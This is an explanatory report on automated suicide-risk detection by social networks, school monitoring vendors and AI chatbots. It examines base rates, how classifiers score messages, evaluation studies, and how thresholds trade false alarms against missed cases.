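# Automated suicide risk detection on online platforms: errors, interventions and the interests of the people flagged

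## What these systems are and where they are used

Automated suicide risk detection uses software to scan what people write, post or search for online and identify those who may be thinking of ending their lives. Social networks run such software on posts and live video. Schools buy it to monitor the accounts and laptops they give students, and AI chatbot companies use it on conversations. Responses to a detection range from showing the person a helpline number to sending police to their home.

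This invented example shows the usual order of events. A sixteen-year-old types "I don't see the point of being here any more" into a document on her school account. Software that the school has bought from a monitoring company gives the sentence a score of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is above the company's threshold of 0.70, the score above which the system acts, so the system raises a flag, a mark that the message or its writer may show suicide risk. An employee of the company then carries out a human review, reading the surrounding lines and deciding whether anything further happens. If the document is a monologue for a drama class, the reviewer closes the case, and the girl may never learn that she was flagged.

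If the student's writing looks like a diary, the reviewer chooses a response, which might be emailing the school counsellor or phoning her parents that night. If nobody answers and the danger looks immediate, the reviewer might ask the police for a welfare check, a visit to see whether a person is safe. These are all forms of escalation, which means passing a case to someone outside the conversation. If the student has not agreed to the visit, it is also a non-consensual intervention, an action that others take for a person's safety without their agreement at the time.

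Real systems leave out stages or change their order. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 school monitoring companies and found that only six described a human review team. Without one, a flag can go straight to a school administrator. Chatbots change the order by responding first. If the girl had typed her sentence into ChatGPT, the model would probably have replied with concern and the number of a crisis line before any person read it.

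### Ideation, attempts and deaths

The 0.82 in the example is a score for a sentence. It does not show whether the girl is thinking about suicide, will attempt it or will die by it, which are separate questions. Suicidal ideation means thinking about ending one's life, with or without a plan. *About Suicide Prevention*, a page by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), defines suicide as death caused by injuring oneself with the intent to die, and an attempt as harming oneself with any intent to end one's life but surviving. A detector's target is what its makers want it to find, which may be expressed ideation, a later attempt or a death.

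The choice matters because the three differ greatly in how common they are. The base rate is the share of scanned people or messages in which the target is present. The main US figures on thoughts and attempts come from the federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), which surveys more than 60,000 people each year. SAMHSA (2026) estimated that in 2025, 13.9 million adults (5.3%) had serious thoughts of suicide, 4.9 million (1.8%) made a plan and 2.3 million (0.9%) attempted it. Among adolescents aged 12 to 17, 10.3% had serious thoughts of suicide, 5.1% made a plan and 2.9% attempted it.

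Deaths are far rarer. Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson (2026), in *Mortality in the United States*, used provisional data to count 48,789 suicides in 2025, almost the same as the 48,824 in 2024. That is about 17 per 100,000 people aged 12 and over. For every death, roughly 340 people reported serious thoughts of suicide in the same year and about 60 reported an attempt.

These numbers are uncertain. Surveys of teenagers disagree by about a factor of two, though they cover slightly different age ranges. CDC's *Suicidal Thoughts & Behavior* reports that 20% of high school students had seriously considered suicide in the past year, based on 2023 data. Hospital records miss most attempts. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, cite a survey in which 9% of high school students reported an attempt but only 2% reported one that injured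 them badly enough to need a doctor or nurse. A developer who checks flags against hospital records will therefore count some real attempts as false alarms. The World Health Organization (WHO) data page *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* reports that about 727,000 people worldwide died by suicide in 2021, and that there may have been more than 20 attempts for each adult death. WHO has to estimate deaths by modelling for 97 of 183 member states because their registration data are too poor to use directly.

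Platforms can observe even less, since people do not type everything they think. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain any sign of suicidal ideation or intent, explicit or implicit. The 0.15% figure is not comparable with the survey's 5.3%, because it covers a week instead of a year and leaves out thoughts that nobody wrote down. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) calculated that it amounts to more than a million users a week.

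### Why finding ideation does not predict death

It is tempting to assume that a system which finds people who express suicidal thoughts has thereby found the people who will die. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, provide a way to check. They gathered 71 studies, covering 4.7 million people, that recorded whether someone had expressed suicidal ideation and whether that person later died by suicide. If expressed ideation is the flag and death is the target, their totals fall into four groups:

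| | Later died by suicide | Did not die by suicide |
|---|---|---|
| **Expressed ideation (flag)** | 2,082 true positives | 125,034 false positives |
| **Expressed no ideation (no flag)** | 3,729 false negatives | 4,538,458 true negatives |

A false positive, or false alarm, is a flag on someone who does not have the target condition. A false negative, or missed case, is someone who has the condition but whom the system does not flag.

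- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags. Here that is 2,082 of the 5,811 people who died, or 36%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 97%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are true cases. Of the 127,116 people who expressed ideation, 1.6% died by suicide.

A test can correctly clear 97% of the people who are in no danger of dying by suicide and still be wrong about more than 98% of those it flags, because people in no danger far outnumber those at risk.

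The raw totals help explain the terms but are less reliable as estimates, because they mix different study designs and two very large studies supply over 90% of the people. McHugh and colleagues' weighted estimates put sensitivity at 41% and specificity at 86%, with wide variation between studies. The settings most like an online platform are those outside psychiatric care, such as general practice, the military and the general population, where sensitivity was 22%, specificity 96% and positive predictive value 0.3%. In these settings, researchers or doctors had recorded no expressed suicidal ideation for nearly four in five of the people who died by suicide, and about three in a thousand of those who had expressed it went on to die by suicide.

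Even a detector that found every expression of ideation without error would predict death only as well as those figures show. A company's claim of accuracy therefore means little unless we know what the system is meant to detect. The 125,034 people in the top right cell are all true positives if the target is ideation, but false positives if it is death.

These studies may understate how well a platform could predict suicide. They mostly recorded ideation once and then followed people for years (nine on average, in the studies that yield the predictive values), but suicidal thoughts come and go over short periods, and a platform may have a message that is thirty seconds old. McHugh and colleagues left open whether measurements closer to the event would do better. However, fewer people come to harm within a shorter window, so the base rate falls and the positive predictive value falls with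 it, as Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. Among patients leaving a psychiatric hospital, for instance, 6.5% harm themselves within a year and only 2.1% within four weeks. The share must be much smaller again over the few hours that concern a reviewer deciding whether to ring the police.

Expressed suicidal ideation is still important. McHugh and colleagues argue that clinicians should keep asking about it because it is a sign of distress, however poorly it predicts suicide. Offering a helpline number is a reasonable response to distress, but sending police to someone's home presumes something closer to a prediction, for which expressed ideation is much weaker evidence.

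### The three settings

Meta, formerly Facebook, has worked with suicide prevention experts since 2006, and its early tools depended on users to report worrying posts. O'Daffer and colleagues note that schools' purchases of monitoring services have risen every year since 2013. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched and soon withdrew Samaritans Radar, an app that scanned Twitter. In November 2017 the Facebook executive Guy Rosen announced in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* that the company's automated detection, already running in the United States, would expand to other countries. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to steer people who write about self-harm towards help. In 2026 both OpenAI and Meta expanded their use of alerts to someone outside a chatbot conversation.

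**Social networks.** On Facebook and Instagram, the software can in principle monitor everyone who posts or streams where the company runs it. The 2017 expansion left out the European Union. Rosen described a system that looks at the text of a post and the comments beneath it, since a friend's "Are you ok?" can be a strong sign that something is wrong. The software also ranks reports so that reviewers see the most worrying ones first, and Rosen wrote that these reached local authorities twice as quickly as others. Meta's *Suicide prevention*, the company's current account, says that a member of its operations team reads a post whether a friend reported it or the software found it and, in serious cases, asks the emergency services for a welfare check.

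Instagram also blocks teenagers' searches for suicide and self-harm content and shows a helpline instead. If a teenager repeats such searches within a short period, Instagram alerts parents who use its supervision tools. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reported that by October 2026 these alerts also covered Facebook and Meta's chatbot, Meta AI.

**School accounts and devices.** These systems monitor children and teenagers because of the school they attend. The best-known American companies are Gaggle, GoGuardian (whose suicide alert product is called Beacon), Bark, Securly and Lightspeed Systems. All five scan students' messages or documents and their web activity, including work in Google and Microsoft accounts. Securly and Lightspeed also offer social media monitoring. The web filters that federal law requires only block pages, whereas these services send the school the alarming text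 with the student's name.

School monitoring also extends beyond the school day. Of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied, 12 advertised monitoring around the clock. Ten said they used AI to raise flags, and two offered crisis responses by their own staff, who could contact the police at their discretion. These figures rely on the companies' own descriptions, collected in the first half of 2024, and one company disclosed almost nothing. In a survey that O'Daffer and colleagues cite, nine in ten secondary school teachers said their school used such technology. Students whose only computer belongs to the school are monitored more than others because they use it for everything, including private searches.

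**Chatbots.** Users often tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. Friends cannot see these conversations and so cannot report them. OpenAI trains the model itself to recognise suicidal intent and refer the user to a crisis line (988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom), according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Separate software monitors conversations and selects which ones go to human reviewers.

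For adults, that second route can lead to a person the user has chosen. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets a user nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring software later detects what looks like a serious risk, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, without the text of the chat. Parents of teenagers with linked accounts can get alerts under a separate scheme.

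The companies have differed on whether to contact police or other first responders. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect the privacy of ChatGPT conversations. In July 2026, Meta announced in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* that it was building ways to alert first responders when someone appears to be at imminent risk.

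### How this differs from a clinician's assessment

Doctors and psychologists also assess suicide risk. They face the same low base rates and are not especially good at prediction either. Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of machine learning, mostly applied to health records, which contain far more information than a single message. They concluded that the algorithms did no better than older questionnaires. The algorithms had classified as low risk more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide.

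Medicine has stopped relying on predictions of suicide risk, at least for patients whom hospitals treat for self-harm. Spittal and colleagues point to British guidelines under which a mental health professional talks with the patient, tries to understand why the self-harm happened, works out what care the patient needs and arranges it. The patient does not have to reach a risk threshold first. Practice varies, though, and one American accreditation body recommends asking every patient over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts. A clinician who knows the patient can also ask what a remark meant. A platform usually has only a fragment of text from a stranger and too many users to interview, so it has little choice but to sort them by score.

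Suicide prediction is also regulated differently in medicine and on social media. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* says that prediction in medicine comes under health privacy law, clinical governance and research rules that require openness and peer review. It quotes the legal scholar Mason Marks, who found that prediction on social media was almost entirely unregulated and that companies often kept their methods as trade secrets. Marks was writing before chatbots came into wide use.

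Still, comparing these systems with a good clinician assumes that the person flagged has access to one. By SAMHSA's figures, only about half of American adults with a mental illness received any mental health treatment in 2025, and about two in five adolescents who had a major depressive episode received none. Many of the people a platform flags might otherwise go unnoticed.

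## How software scores a message for suicide risk

To build software that scores messages for suicide risk, developers collect old messages and have people label the ones that show risk. They then train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to reproduce those labels. For each new message, the classifier returns a number showing how closely the text resembles the messages that people labelled as risky. The score of 0.82 in the example of the sixteen-year-old measures this resemblance, and does not mean an 82% chance of a suicide attempt. Its meaning depends on whose messages the developers collected, who labelled them and what question the labellers had to answer.

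### Facebook's early classifier

Facebook (2018) described in some detail how its engineers built such a system. According to a 2021 notice, the description may be out of date, so it covers the early system and not necessarily the current one.

Friends and relatives were missing many worrying posts on Facebook and reporting others too late, so the company's engineers first asked experts for words and phrases associated with suicide. Matching posts against this list worked badly because people use the same words in very different situations. Facebook gave the example of someone complaining about having so much homework that "I just wanna kill myself". A phrase list treats that complaint the same as a sincere statement.

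The engineers then turned to machine learning, which can combine many weak signals. They trained a model on posts that friends and family had reported, along with the decisions trained reviewers had made about those posts under the company's content rules. The model was therefore trained to predict whether a reviewer would judge that a post expressed suicidal thoughts. Facebook mentioned no data on what later happened to the people who wrote the posts.

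The first version split each post into chunks of one or more words and compared how often each chunk appeared in posts that did and did not express suicidal thoughts. Chunks that were much more common in the first group got a high weight, and chunks that were much more common in the second got a negative one. With invented weights of +2.0 for "want to die", +0.6 for "can't sleep" and −1.3 for "homework", "So much homework I want to die" scores 0.7 and "can't sleep, want to die" scores 2.6. The negative weight for "homework" lowers the scores of exaggerated complaints about homework, but it also lowers the score of a student who mentions homework in real despair.

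Facebook trained one classifier on the text of posts and another on the comments beneath them. A random forest, an algorithm that combines the outputs of many decision trees, then scored each post using both classifiers' results, the time of day, the day of the week and whether the post was on the person's own timeline or a friend's. If the score was high enough, the post went to a reviewer.

Later the engineers added a neural network that places words with similar meanings close together, so that an unfamiliar phrase can score like a familiar one. They also trained a classifier on individual comments from posts that reviewers had passed on for possible in-person help. Friends of people in imminent danger tended to write comments like "Tell me where you are", while less urgent posts drew comments like "Call anytime". Such comments help to distinguish an emergency from a post that is only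 sad. Facebook did not publish the formula its software used to rank reports.

In the best-performing version, text accounted for 80% of the total importance of the algorithm's inputs, and circumstances such as the number of reactions made up the rest. Facebook ran several classifiers together to raise sensitivity, but gave no figures for sensitivity or false positives.

Because the system relies heavily on friends' reactions, it has less information about someone whose posts get no comments, and isolated people may be among those who most need help. The training posts also came from people whose friends had noticed something wrong, so the classifier presumably learned less about posts that friends overlook.

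### Keywords and classifiers in school tools

School monitoring companies disclose much less. GoGuardian's *About Beacon* describes its suicide alert product as a multi-category classifier that analyses searches, social media, email and web apps. GoGuardian's *How Beacon works* adds that people experienced in recognising and responding to mental health risks labelled the training data. That is a better start than using untrained labellers, but the page omits how many labellers there were and how often they agreed.

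Keywords still play a part in such products. *GoGuardian Launches New Suicide Prevention Technology Allowing Schools to Help At-Risk Students*, the launch announcement published by the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention on its website, refers to "contextual analytics of phrases, patterns and keywords". A common way to combine the two methods is to select candidate messages with a word list, which takes little computing, and then run a classifier on the surrounding text. The classifier can remove some of the word list's false alarms, but it never receives messages that contain none of the listed words, so it can't flag them.

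EFF, a digital rights group, found that keywords in GoGuardian's system flagged medical, news and general educational websites. Its findings cover flagged web pages in general, so they do not give an error rate for suicide alerts.

### Moderation scores and clinical prompts

Many companies that build on AI models send messages to a moderation service, which returns a score for each type of harmful content. OpenAI's service gives separate scores for self-harm in general, intent to self-harm and instructions for self-harm. Developers designed these services to find content that breaks a platform's rules, not to judge how much danger the writer is in.

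A newer method is to give a general-purpose language model the message and written definitions of several severity levels, then ask it to choose a level. The definitions usually come from the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a clinical tool that distinguishes, for example, a passive wish not to exist from active thoughts with a plan.

Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, compared the two methods on 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. A psychiatrist had put each post into one of four levels:

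- Indicator: suicide comes up, but there is no clear sign that the writer is at risk.
- Ideation: the writer expresses passive suicidal thoughts or serious distress.
- Behavior: the writer has active thoughts with signs of planning or urgency.
- Attempt: the post describes a past or imminent attempt, or an acute crisis.

The results below use the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four risk levels, so a method cannot score well if it misses a rare level. High-risk F1 measures only how well a method separates the upper two levels from the lower two.

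| Method | Exact level correct | Macro F1 | High-risk F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI moderation scores | 49% | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Classifier trained on word frequencies | 57% | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with clinical prompt | 59% | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, told to reason first | 45% | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Claude Fable 5 with clinical prompt | 52% | 0.52 | 0.77 |

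The moderation scores separated more severe posts from less severe ones about as well as any other method did. They were poor at finer distinctions and tended to put posts in the top category, including 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts. A company that treats a high moderation score as an emergency will therefore overreact to many people.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, chose the exact level most often, but it was still wrong about two posts in five, usually by only one level. Larger models did no better. The word-frequency classifier chose the exact level almost as often even though it never chose the Ideation level, so the percentage correct is a poor guide by itself.

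Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge a serious problem with their comparison. The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, labelled all 516 posts and wrote the prompt, so the language models had instructions from the person who marked their answers. He wrote the prompt before labelling anything, and when two other psychiatrists rated 20 of the posts, no two ratings differed by more than one level. That helps, but 20 posts is a small sample. The team also chose by hand the cut-offs that turned moderation scores into levels. The study is good evidence that a moderation score does not measure severity, but because the team did not test the same language models with a plain prompt, it does not establish that the clinical wording made them better.

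Asking a model to reason before answering lowered its accuracy on these long, untidy posts. On a second set of 405 short sentences written by a clinician, it raised accuracy from 72% to 77%. A prompt tuned on one kind of text may therefore not work on another.

Training a model on labelled posts can take this approach further. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (Li, Li and Gao, 2026) used 1,635 Reddit posts from 153 people and the same four levels. The model receives a "card" for each level, with a definition, rules for what counts and what doesn't, and the levels that people often confuse with it. It answers yes or no for each card. A small extra classifier trained on the model's internal state as it answers performed better than the answers themselves. On posts by people whose writing wasn't used in training, the classifier raised macro F1 from 0.80 to 0.82 and sensitivity for Attempt,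 the most severe level, from 67% to 74%. About a quarter of Attempt posts still received a lower level.

### When the same message gets different answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the output of commercial services can also vary between calls. A message near the threshold may therefore be flagged on one call and not on another.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, measured how often repeating a message changes the decision made by Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages on platforms with young users. He sent 2,332 invented messages to the same version three times in one day. The decision differed between runs for 74 of them, or 3.2%. The test covered fraud, gambling harm and bullying but not self-harm, so it gives only a rough idea of how often a suicide detector might change its decision. Many of the messages were also deliberately hard to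 classify, and decisions on ordinary ones would probably change less often. A consultancy engaged by the vendor paid for the study, though the vendor had no editorial control.

*Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Karnam and Joshi, 2026) describes a system that asks a language model for a verdict repeatedly until one answer is clearly ahead. If no answer is clearly ahead after a set number of tries, the case moves to a second stage, then a third, and finally to a clinician. On 161 chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm, the false positive rate fell from 15.9% with a single call to 9.5%. This 40% reduction amounts to roughly four wrong flags instead of seven. The system made more than 80 calls per response.

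The share of missed cases stayed at about 28% however many times the system asked the model. On a second set of Reddit posts, every working version missed the same five of 50 posts from r/SuicideWatch. Repetition evens out random variation but doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time. Some of the apparent misses were labelling errors. Karnam and Joshi found that annotators had marked some appropriate chatbot refusals as unsafe.

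### Context within and between conversations

A single message often contains too little information to judge suicide risk. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined messages in context, using 20 public Chinese-language Telegram groups about suicide. The researchers' software searched for messages containing any of about 3,500 words or phrases, then added the surrounding messages, up to about 30 within an hour. This produced 13,312 stretches of conversation, which the researchers sorted into six categories.

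Researchers tested more than 40 language models with and without the surrounding messages. Removing the context lowered macro F1 for most models, but often by only a few points. GPT-5 fell from 0.72 to 0.69, and Seed-OSS-36B, one of the best performers, fell from 0.77 to 0.71. Timing mattered more for the most urgent cases. The models were poor at recognising suicide attempts from the first part of a conversation and improved only once they had most of it, but a live system has to act on whatever people have written so far.

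Messages to chatbots are also hard to score because a person can start a new conversation at any time. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT on Monday that his family would be better off without him. On Thursday, in a new chat, he asks for help with a letter to his children. The second message looks ordinary unless the system has some record of the first.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a method, announced in May, for taking account of signs of risk from earlier conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning records them in "safety summaries", which are short factual notes. ChatGPT can use a note in a later conversation when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, for example to respond more cautiously or steer the person towards support. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and separates them from the memory that personalises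 ChatGPT. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations. They improved by 39% across separate conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy over more than 4,000 evaluations.

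The 50% improvement in safe responses is hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no starting point. It could mean a rise from 40% to 60% of cases, or from 60% to 90%. The test conversations imitated high-risk situations, so the results do not show how often the system writes a note about someone who is in no danger, such as a novelist, or whether real users were any better off. The accuracy score matters more here than it would for a single reply, because a mistake in a note can affect later conversations until the note expires. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the notes, but an average over everyday chats would barely reflect the experience of the few people with a wrong note.

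### How software misreads people

Schoolwork and fiction cause many false alarms. A student's answer to the essay question "Explain why Juliet wants to die" will be full of alarming words. An Associated Press analysis (Fortune, 2025) covered more than 1,200 alerts that Gaggle sent to the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. The alerts covered everything Gaggle looks for, including nudity, so the share of non-issues among suicide alerts alone could be higher or lower.

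Software can also misread irony. "Lost again, I'm done with life" is probably ironic after a football match but may be serious after a divorce. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, experts rated a message with explicit suicidal words as low risk because a friend's reply showed that the writer had just lost a game. Facebook also uses comments for this kind of context.

Messages about someone else are difficult to score because people disagree about the right answer. The scale that Krishnan and colleagues used would put "My friend keeps saying she wants to disappear. What should I do?" at the lowest level, because the writer is not at risk. Karnam and Joshi counted every r/SuicideWatch post as unsafe, so when their system cleared a post from a carer asking how to help someone, they counted it as a missed case. Tuzhykov treated reports of harm happening to another person as something a moderator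 should know about. Tuteliq Detect flagged only 64% of these reports, compared with 95% of messages from people doing the harm. A suicide detector can wrongly flag the writer of such a message as at risk, or miss the person the writer is worried about.

Software can mistake a past event for present danger. Krishnan and colleagues' top risk level covers attempts "past or imminent", so a model that follows the definition literally could put someone who writes "I tried to end my life ten years ago and I'm glad I'm still here" at the same level as someone in immediate danger. Software can avoid this kind of error, at least with simpler subjects. Tuteliq Detect flagged none of 126 invented accounts by victims of incidents that were already over.

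Indirect wording mainly causes missed cases. Someone may write "I just want everything to go quiet" and never mention death. In Wang and colleagues' data, 38% of high-risk conversations contained only indirect signals such as metaphors, slang and sound-alike words. Of the five posts that Karnam and Joshi's system always missed, two expressed distress indirectly and two explicitly denied suicidal intent.

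People also invent private codes. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental health chatbot, who had explained a set of symbols and colours that stood for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in code, the separate safety classifier did not react, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources.

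Languages other than English add to all these problems. Facebook had fewer training examples in some languages and tried to fill the gap by linking words with similar meanings across languages. That works less well for slang and wordplay, which often have no equivalent in other languages. But Tuteliq Detect caught harmful messages in Ukrainian, and in mixtures of Ukrainian with Russian or English, at least as often as in English. This does not show whether suicide detectors would do as well, and Krishnan and colleagues, for example, tested only English.

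### Why forum tests do not carry over to ordinary messages

Most published tests use posts from forums about suicide or mental health, because researchers can find enough relevant text there. These tests can produce very high scores. Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals*, tried to identify people before they first posted on r/SuicideWatch. They compared the earlier Reddit activity of 500 people who later posted there with that of 500 people who had never taken part in any mental health forum. Their best model classified 95.5% correctly.

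This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the comparison group left out everyone who had discussed anxiety, depression or any other mental health problem in a dedicated forum. A model could do well by separating people with mental health problems from people who never mention them. On a real platform, it would also have to separate depressed people who are suicidal from the much larger number who are not. The label is also only a stand-in for suicidal ideation. Two psychologists read the histories of 150 of the people who had posted on r/SuicideWatch and found that 84% of the first posts there disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an acute crisis.

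The test's proportions are also unrealistic, since half the people in it belonged to the group the model was meant to detect. In the month of Reddit data that Shimgekar and colleagues used, only about one post in 1,800 was on r/SuicideWatch. At a base rate anywhere near that, most of the model's flags would be false alarms. Krishnan and colleagues warn against using their data to predict how many alerts a platform would get, because all their posts came from a crisis forum and they deliberately looked for more posts at the rarer levels. Their data contain no everyday material such as recipes, football chat or history essays, which makes up much of what a live system scans.

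Removing difficult cases makes a test easier still. Three psychology graduate students labelled a first batch of 300 conversations for Wang and colleagues. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement rose from 0.57 to 0.73 after three rounds of clearer instructions. The team later discarded conversations that had no majority label. That is reasonable when building a dataset, but a platform has to decide what to do with every message, including those experts would disagree about.

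Even perfect agreement between labellers would show only that they interpret a text in the same way. The labellers have not spoken to the writer and do not know what happened to them afterwards.

A better test takes a random sample of real conversations and has clinicians read all of them. Stamatis and colleagues did this with 600 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which develops Ash. The clinicians, who did not know how the software had classified the conversations, found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six of them. A language model that Slingshot uses to audit its chats flagged all six, along with five of the other 594.

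With only six cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 54% to 100%. The team also ran a larger audit of 20,000 conversations, in which clinicians confirmed 80 cases that Ash's live safety classifier had missed. The chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of these, and the other three concerned self-injury. The clinicians read only conversations that the auditing model had flagged and the live classifier had not. Nobody checked the 456 that both had flagged, so the audit does not show how often the live classifier raises false alarms.

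Finding enough true cases takes clinicians a lot of time. If 1% of conversations contain one, as in the random sample, clinicians would have to read about 10,000 conversations to find 100. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, they would have to review about 67,000 users to find the same number.

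## Thresholds, false alarms and missed cases

Signs of suicide risk are so rare in everyday messages that even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. The positive predictive value, the share of flags that are true cases, depends on the detector's sensitivity, its specificity and the base rate:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

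Sensitivity times base rate is the share of all users whom the software flags correctly, and the term after the plus sign is the share it flags wrongly.

### A worked calculation for ChatGPT

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This figure can serve as the base rate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users above 900 million. OpenAI gave no sensitivity or specificity with its estimate, so this example assumes that the software flags 90% of the users who show such signs in a given week and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

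- 0.15% of 900 million is 1.35 million users who show explicit signs.
- The software flags 90% of them, which makes 1.2 million true flags, and misses 135,000.
- It also flags 1% of the other 898.65 million users, which makes 9 million false flags.
- Of 10.2 million flags in total, 1.2 million are right, or about 12%.

By September 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). That raises every count by a third but leaves the 12% unchanged, because the number of users doesn't appear in the formula.

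The result depends most on the assumed specificity. At 99.9% instead of 99%, false flags fall to about 900,000 and 57% of flags are right. OpenAI's real specificity may well be above 99%, because its estimate of how many users have these conversations is only 0.15%. If that is a count of the users its software flagged, wrong flags can't exceed 0.15% of users. But OpenAI did not say whether it had corrected the count for errors, and the software that measures how common these conversations are may differ from the software that triggers alerts. The company warned that small changes in measurement can shift the numbers a lot and that its estimates may change materially. It also wrote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of true cases.

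The study of the Ash chatbot by Stamatis and colleagues suggests that a specificity of 99% is at least a realistic assumption. Their auditing model wrongly flagged five of 594 conversations, which gives a specificity of 99.2%. Six of its 11 flags were right, but about 1% of the conversations contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If that rate were only 0.15% and the model performed equally well, about 15% of its flags would be right.

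In the ChatGPT example, 99% is the specificity for a user over a whole week, which is much harder to reach than 99% for a single message. Suppose someone sends 100 harmless messages in a week and the software wrongly flags 1% of them. If the errors are independent, that person has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. To bring the chance down to 1%, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than one message in 10,000. Real errors are not independent, since a crime novelist may set off the software every week while most people never do. A company that advertises "99% accuracy" should say whether it means messages, conversations or people.

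### Rarer targets and higher thresholds

The calculation so far covers only whether the software finds people who have written something worrying. The target could instead be a suicide attempt or a death by suicide in the following week. About 0.9% of American adults attempt suicide in a year, which is roughly 0.017% a week if the attempts are evenly spread and nobody makes more than one. For deaths, Spittal and colleagues use a rate of 0.01% a year in the general population, or about 0.0002% a week. Neither rate is specific to ChatGPT's users.

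The table applies these rates to 900 million users. The last row uses the original target again but with a higher threshold, which is assumed to lower sensitivity to 60% and raise specificity to 99.9%. Both of these figures are invented.

| Target | Sensitivity / specificity (assumed) | True flags | False flags | Missed cases | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs in conversation | 90% / 99% | 1.2 million | 9.0 million | 135,000 | 12% |
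| Attempt within a week | 90% / 99% | 140,000 | 9.0 million | 16,000 | 1.5% |
| Death within a week | 90% / 99% | 1,600 | 9.0 million | 170 | 0.02% |
| Explicit signs, higher threshold | 60% / 99.9% | 810,000 | 0.9 million | 540,000 | 47% |

The number of false flags barely changes across the first three rows, because nearly everyone is a non-case whatever the target is, but the number of true flags falls sharply. When the target is death, only about one flag in 5,800 is correct, even assuming a sensitivity far higher than researchers have achieved.

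Raising the threshold cuts the number of cases reviewers have to read from 10.2 million a week to 1.7 million, and nearly half of the flags are right. But the software then misses 540,000 people who show explicit signs, four times as many as before. It would also still predict deaths poorly. With 60% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, about one flag in 870 would be followed by a death within the week.

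No formula can determine the right threshold, because it depends on how much a response helps people flagged correctly and how much it harms people flagged by mistake. On alerts to parents, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* accepts that the company will sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, and argues that this is better than staying silent. In August 2025 OpenAI also acknowledged that some content it should have blocked had got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe it was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. Unless the classifier itself improves, a threshold low enough to catch more of this content will also catch more harmless content.

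### The limits of suicide prediction

Researchers have tried for decades to predict suicide among patients. The older tools were mostly questionnaires that sorted patients into high and low risk. Carter, Milner and colleagues pooled studies of these questionnaires and found that 5.5% of the patients rated high-risk later died by suicide. For self-harm the figure was 26.3%, or 16.1% in the high-quality studies.

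In a 2025 review in *PLOS Medicine*, Spittal and colleagues examined whether machine learning had done better. Four of the review's authors had also worked on the earlier one. Its 53 studies contained 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms identified 45% of suicides with a specificity of 95%, and 6% of the patients they flagged died by suicide. For self-harm treated in hospital, sensitivity was 46%, specificity was 95%, and 17% of flags were correct. These predictive values are almost the same as those of the questionnaires, but the two reviews covered different patients, so the comparison is rough.

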